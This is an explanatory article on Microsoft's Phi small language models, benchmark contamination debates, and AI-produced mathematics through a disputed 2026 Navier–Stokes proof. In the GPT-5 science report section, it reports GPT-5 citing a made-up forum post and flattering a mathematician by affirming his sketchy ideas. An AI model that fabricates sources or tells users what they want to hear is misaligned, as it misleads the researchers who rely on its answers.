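| phi-1 (June 2023) | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion | 50.6% on HumanEval (coding) |
| phi-1.5 (September 2023) | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 73.4% on WinoGrande (common sense) |
| Phi-2 (late 2023) | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 61.1% on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
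| Phi-3-mini (April 2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 69% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |

To train phi-1.5, Li, Bubeck and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 topics to their training data (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). They also trained a network of the same design on only filtered web text and code. On WinoGrande, this web-only network scored 60.4%, compared with 73.4% for phi-1.5 and 69.1% for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On GSM8K, the web-only network scored below 3%, while phi-1.5 reached 40.2% by writing short programs to compute its answers.

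The synthetic text helped less with knowledge. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that Li and colleagues said arguably relies more on memorized knowledge, phi-1.5 and the web-only network scored almost the same, 47.6% and 47.8%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 57.1%. It also scored higher than phi-1.5 on MMLU, 45.3% to 37.6%. A small network has less room to store facts, even when its training text explains them better.

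Li and colleagues also reported that phi-1.5 produced less toxic output, which they attributed to the absence of web text in its training data. They wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke offensive replies and graded the answers by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 54 for Llama 2 and 50 for Falcon, both models with 7 billion parameters. The explanation is plausible, but those models also differ from phi-1.5 in size and design, and the team was grading answers to its own prompts.

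In *Phi-2*, Microsoft Research announced that the next model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at multi-step reasoning. It was well ahead on coding (53.7% to 38.3%) but slightly behind on the math benchmark GSM8K (61.1% to 64.1%). Phi-3-mini was small enough to run on a phone, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) rated its overall performance close to that of GPT-3.5.

Bubeck argued that good data can partly replace scale. The comparisons with web-only training support this, but the models' scale also grew over the series. Phi-3-mini processed about 65 times as many tokens in training as phi-1. Phi-1 also depended on much larger models, since GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks in its training data and GPT-4 rated the code. The series showed that a small model can acquire some of a large model's skills with relatively little compute, but not that anyone could have reached those skills without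 building the large model.

### Had the models seen the test?

GPT-3.5 was probably trained on much of the web, including discussions of popular benchmarks, so the exercises it wrote for phi-1 might have contained reworded test questions. Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this and found four HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, all harmless coincidences. However, matching runs of words misses paraphrases. LMSYS (2023) found a reworded test question in CodeAlpaca, another set of model-written training data, and noted that the phi-1 team had found similar cases in its own data.

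The team therefore deleted exercises whose code resembled a HumanEval solution and trained the model again. Removing the closest 42,500 left the score at 50.6%. Removing 354,000, about 40% of the total, lowered it to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder achieved with a special prompt. This is good evidence that phi-1 was not simply repeating answers from the exercises.

The same experiment shows where phi-1's lead came from. By the broadest definition of resemblance, 116 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 59.5% of these and StarCoder 45.7%. On the other 48 problems, phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%. A separate team wrote 50 unusual new problems, on which GPT-4 scored phi-1 at 52% and StarCoder at 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues called this "significantly higher", but one point on 50 problems is too small a difference to be meaningful.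 On unfamiliar problems phi-1 was about level with StarCoder, which is still impressive for a model a twelfth of the size.

Phi-1.5 drew more suspicion. Pratyush Maini described tests by the AI researcher Susan Zhang in which the model solved math problems perfectly in a benchmark's format but made mistakes when the format changed slightly. She took this as a sign of memorization and called on Microsoft to release the training data. Rylan Schaeffer's satirical paper *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023) presented a tiny model, phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), that got perfect scores by training only on benchmarks.

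Zhang's result could reflect memorization, or the model may be able to do the arithmetic only in a familiar layout. Gunasekar and colleagues had already reported that grammatical mistakes in a prompt made phi-1 perform much worse. Changing the numbers while keeping the layout would distinguish the two explanations.

Maini was more worried about the choice of topics. A team that knows what a benchmark covers can have textbooks written on those subjects, and the model will do well without having seen any of the questions. He did not accuse the team of doing this deliberately, but he found phi-1.5 weak on material unlike its training data. On a standard measure of next-token prediction, it was on average 2.1 times worse than OPT, an older model of the same size, across a varied collection of real text. It also did worse than a similar-sized Falcon model at explaining 120 items of internet slang.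 Training on the web would help with both tasks, so these results show that phi-1.5 was narrow but are not evidence of cheating.

The best outside test came from the company Scale AI. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. The new set, called GSM1k, matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in the same time. Harder questions were therefore unlikely to explain why a model scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

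Phi-2 fell from 56.6% on the old problems to 50.4% on the new ones, and phi-1.5 from 32.4% to 27.4%. Four versions of Phi-3 lost between 1.1 and 4.4 points. GPT-4 gained about one point, and the largest drop in the study was eight points. Phi-2's drop reversed one of Phi's best-known comparisons, since it narrowly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the old problems but lost to it on the new ones, by 50.4% to 54.4%. The old scores exaggerated the Phi models' ability, but Phi-2 still solved half of a set of problems that it cannot have seen, with about a twenty-fifth of that Llama 2 model's parameters. Phi-1.5 still beat the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

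Copied questions probably explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points, as one would expect if they had memorized some of it, but the correlation was only 0.36. One heavily overfitted model showed little sign of having seen the questions, while the Llemma models had a few of the questions in their training data and lost almost no points. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggested that developers may also collect data that resembles a benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score, either of which can inflate a score without any leak.

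In its Phi-2 announcement, Microsoft Research acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data and pointed to the phi-1 checks. Those checks covered coding exercises, not the mathematics in later models. Microsoft also tested Phi-2 on its own private datasets, where the model again beat Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 2 on average. This is stronger evidence against leakage, but outsiders could not repeat the test. For commercial reasons, the phi-1 team had also withheld some details of how it generated the synthetic text.

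### Phi and synthetic data since 2024

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, two months after announcing Bubeck's departure. It has 14 billion parameters, the same number as the medium-sized Phi-3. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two models before fine-tuning and shows that Phi-4 scored higher on seven of eight benchmarks, by up to 10.3 points.

Microsoft is replacing Phi in some of its main products. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct* that a 2.3-billion-parameter model called Aion Instruct replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser in November 2026. Microsoft describes the new model as smaller and faster than Phi-4-mini, with comparable quality on everyday tasks. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026) that Windows will also switch from its built-in model, Phi Silica, to Aion.

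Researchers have continued to work on synthetic textbooks. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that these textbooks work better when the material is organized like a whole book, a step beyond rewording existing passages. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) addresses the dependence on a larger teacher by having a model learn how documents in its own training collection relate to one another and then write new ones.

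Contamination also remains a problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study "soft contamination", in which training data contains questions with the same meaning as test questions but different wording. They warn that benchmark scores then give a biased estimate of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

Researchers can at least measure such effects through controlled training, by removing the suspect material and training again. Bubeck's team did this with phi-1's exercises. To do the same for GPT-4's unicorn, someone would have to remove the drawings of animals from its training data and retrain the model. Only people with the data can run such an experiment, though, and Microsoft kept much of Phi's training data private.

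## Research mathematics as a test: from a 2024 debate to the Navier–Stokes proof

Asking a model to prove a new theorem avoids much of the contamination problem, because a proof that nobody has found before cannot be in the training data. Mathematicians or a computer can also check whether the proof is right. In December 2024, soon after his move to OpenAI, Bubeck debated whether language models would produce such theorems. The Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024) gives the motion as "Current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques" of the kind needed for major conjectures such as P ≠ NP. That conjecture states that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Bubeck spoke for the motion and Tom McCoy of Yale spoke against it.

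McCoy was the lead author of "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), which argued that training a language model to predict text affects everything it does. He and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were likely strings of words and 13% of those that were unlikely, although the decoding procedure is identical. If the same is true of proofs, a model will do best on those that resemble arguments people have written many times and worst on those that need a new technique. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, three months before the debate. McCoy's team found that o1 did much better than earlier models but showed the same pattern.

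The best argument for Bubeck's side was how fast the models were improving. He later recalled being impressed in 2022 that Google's Minerva model could draw a line through points on a grid. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck said that at a conference in about late 2024, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could never solve open research problems.

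### A step-size problem

In August 2025 Bubeck tried GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, on convex optimization, the subject of his 2014 monograph. Gradient descent is a method for finding the minimum of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, where each step is η times the slope. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the slope, which limits how sharply the function can bend. A classical result guarantees that the method converges for convex functions if η is below 2/L. A recent paper had studied a new question about which values of η guarantee that each step lowers the function by no more than the step before.

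The first version of the paper proved that any η up to 1/L works, and that some values above 1.75/L fail. The second version closed the gap by proving that any η up to 1.75/L works. Bubeck uploaded only the first version to GPT-5 Pro and asked for a better bound. After about 17 minutes, it produced a proof for η up to 1.5/L, and Bubeck checked that it was correct.

Write gₖ for the slope at step k, and Dₖ for the amount by which that step lowers the function. By combining standard inequalities for convex functions, GPT-5 Pro showed that

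Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) |gₖ₊₁ − gₖ|².

The right-hand side is never negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the drops never grow.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) reports that the model did not search the web and that its argument differs from the one in the second version. If the model had memorized the second version, it would probably have given that version's better bound. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found the improvement in hours and most in a few days. The improvement was real mathematics, but it used familiar tools and fell short of what the human authors had already done.

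### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who heads OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) recounts that the post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

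Bubeck had also written "found solutions", and The Decoder criticized him for using an ambiguous phrase when he knew what GPT-5 had done. In 2026 he said that the ten solutions had come mostly from searching the literature, and that many people had read his post as a claim of new proofs. He added that OpenAI's models had by then produced more than ten new solutions good enough for journals.

The searches were impressive in themselves. A side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper answered one problem from 1958. Most of the work behind that answer was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For another problem, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short missing step.

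### The GPT-5 science report

Bubeck and 13 co-authors published their "science acceleration" report that November. It collects case studies, mostly told by the scientists who had used GPT-5, of known results that the model rediscovered, literature searches, collaborations and new results. Four of the new results are in mathematics. They concern an Erdős problem, the limits of online algorithms, the number of small patterns inside tree-shaped networks, and networks that change over time.

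The Erdős problem, number 848 on Bloom's site, is to find the largest possible set of whole numbers up to N such that, for any members a and b (which may be equal), ab + 1 is divisible by a perfect square greater than 1. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, working with GPT-5, proved that no such set is larger once N is large enough.

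Other cases show how much the model depended on its user. When the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, it wrongly answered that there were none of interest. After he gave it the simpler case of empty space in a new session, it solved the original problem. Lupsasca had already published the answer, so he knew to reject the first attempt. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers estimated that GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours by pointing him to a useful lemma. But he had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution, and when he offered it sketchy ideas, it tended to tell him that they worked.

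The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It argued for a wrong answer, at one point citing a forum post it had made up, and then produced an elegant proof of a correct lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. Even specialists can therefore mistake a proof reproduced from the literature for a new one.

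The report's main weakness as evidence, like that of "Sparks", is that it is a selection of examples. Bubeck and colleagues included failures and warned that results could depend on small details of the prompt, but they did not say how many problems people had tried.

### Mathematics and "AGI time"

On an OpenAI podcast in April 2026, Bubeck explained why he considers mathematics a test of general intelligence. A proof may take days or years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake can ruin it, so a system that proves hard theorems must be able to find and fix its own errors. The problems are also clearly stated, and people can agree on whether an answer is correct. He said OpenAI's training methods were not specific to mathematics, so he expected similar progress in biology and materials science.

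The other guest, Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA, gave the example of a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's method, a faster relative of gradient descent. He had worked on it for more than 40 hours without success, then solved it with ChatGPT in 12 hours over three evenings. He caught the model's errors and chose which ideas to follow.

Bubeck measures progress in "AGI time", meaning how long a stretch of human thinking a model can reproduce. In 2026 he put it at days or even a week, up from minutes two years earlier, with weeks and months as the next goal. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses a similar scale but asks for more breadth. A "one-day AGI" would have to beat people at many kinds of day-long tasks, including negotiating business deals. Mathematics can't show that a model has reached that level. Its answers are easy to check, which makes it a good test but also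 an unusually good subject for training, because a computer can reject wrong answers in large numbers. Nobody can check business deals or biological theories that way.

Both guests warned about careless use of AI. Ryu said that a generation of programmers was losing the ability to use debuggers, the tools for tracing faults in code. They also said that people without mathematical training who post long AI-written proofs online are usually wrong. Bubeck called it dangerous to claim that the world no longer needs scientists. Bubeck seems to have said little in public about the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems, the danger that most concerns AI safety researchers.

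### The Navier–Stokes proof

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models were solving well-known problems with much less help. In May the company released a model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported ten more results on long-standing problems. A Millennium Prize problem followed on September 8, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

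The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid has velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and constant density, which for simplicity is 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of pressure, friction and an outside force f, such as gravity. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force reaches infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

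The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to find the force that would cause it, but that force normally blows up too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. The other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach by stacking infinitely many smooth layers of flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they could produce singularities this way, but the combined force was too rough to meet the prize's conditions.

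OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1 it assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

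The proof settles the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. Scientific American noted that many experts had imagined a version with no outside force, and that it is unclear whether the method can work without one. Some mathematicians may therefore regard the force as a loophole.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that a smooth force can make the Euler equations blow up. They announced it on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI recognizes that they were first to prove that result, and Buckmaster and Alpöge do not claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI also acknowledges that it began its work after hearing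 a rumour, which it later connected to the pair.

The two sides disagree about what happened when OpenAI contacted the mathematicians on September 6. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship." He also wrote that when he said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. He rejected Bubeck's statement that the model had needed "very little human input", and he declined OpenAI's proposals for releasing the results.

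Bubeck answered on September 8, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said he had "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He confirmed the career remark, apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had withdrawn it immediately. He described Buckmaster's side of the call as "a litany of slander." His first message to Alpöge had offered the pair "all the academic accolades." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and his colleagues had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout."

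Buckmaster and Bubeck may be describing the same proposal, since the sentence about authorship doesn't name a paper. OpenAI's own description partly supports Buckmaster on the question of human input. Its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and used Codex, its coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Bubeck said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so their help was probably more organizational than mathematical.

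It is harder to tell whether the pair's work influenced the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used a very different method from theirs, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. The similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

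Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data. That depends partly on whether they used business or personal accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. The agents' logs would also help answer the question, if OpenAI released them.

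The dispute matters more for credit and for researchers' trust in these tools than for judging what language models can do, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof also came largely from language models. If their drafts did help OpenAI's agents, the agents had less to do, but they still had to get from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes.

### Was the motion right?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%; the 2025 report had given no such rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The success rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the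 exercise because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten problems.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. In November AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. P versus NP was still open in early December, but the motion named it only as an example, so the other proofs are enough to show that AI can resolve major conjectures.

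Whether AI did so with "new proof techniques" varies from case to case. The Navier–Stokes proof built on a human programme. Another October result, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, worked largely by making two existing methods compatible. The Unique Games proof better supports Bubeck's view. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that she studied it closely with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and other specialists. McCoy's cipher results are still consistent with a model that fails on most of the problems it tries, but they don't support the claim that models can't go beyond what people have already written.

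The remaining question is what "current LLM scaling methodology" meant. If it meant training ever larger models on more text, the motion remains unproven, because the later models also had extensive training in reasoning. But o1 had introduced that kind of training before the debate, so it is fair to count it among the methods of 2024. Teams of 10,000 agents are harder to include, though most of the October results didn't need them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Bubeck was right about how far the models would get, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about how it trained the latest ones for outsiders to say whether scaling the methods of 2024 was enough.
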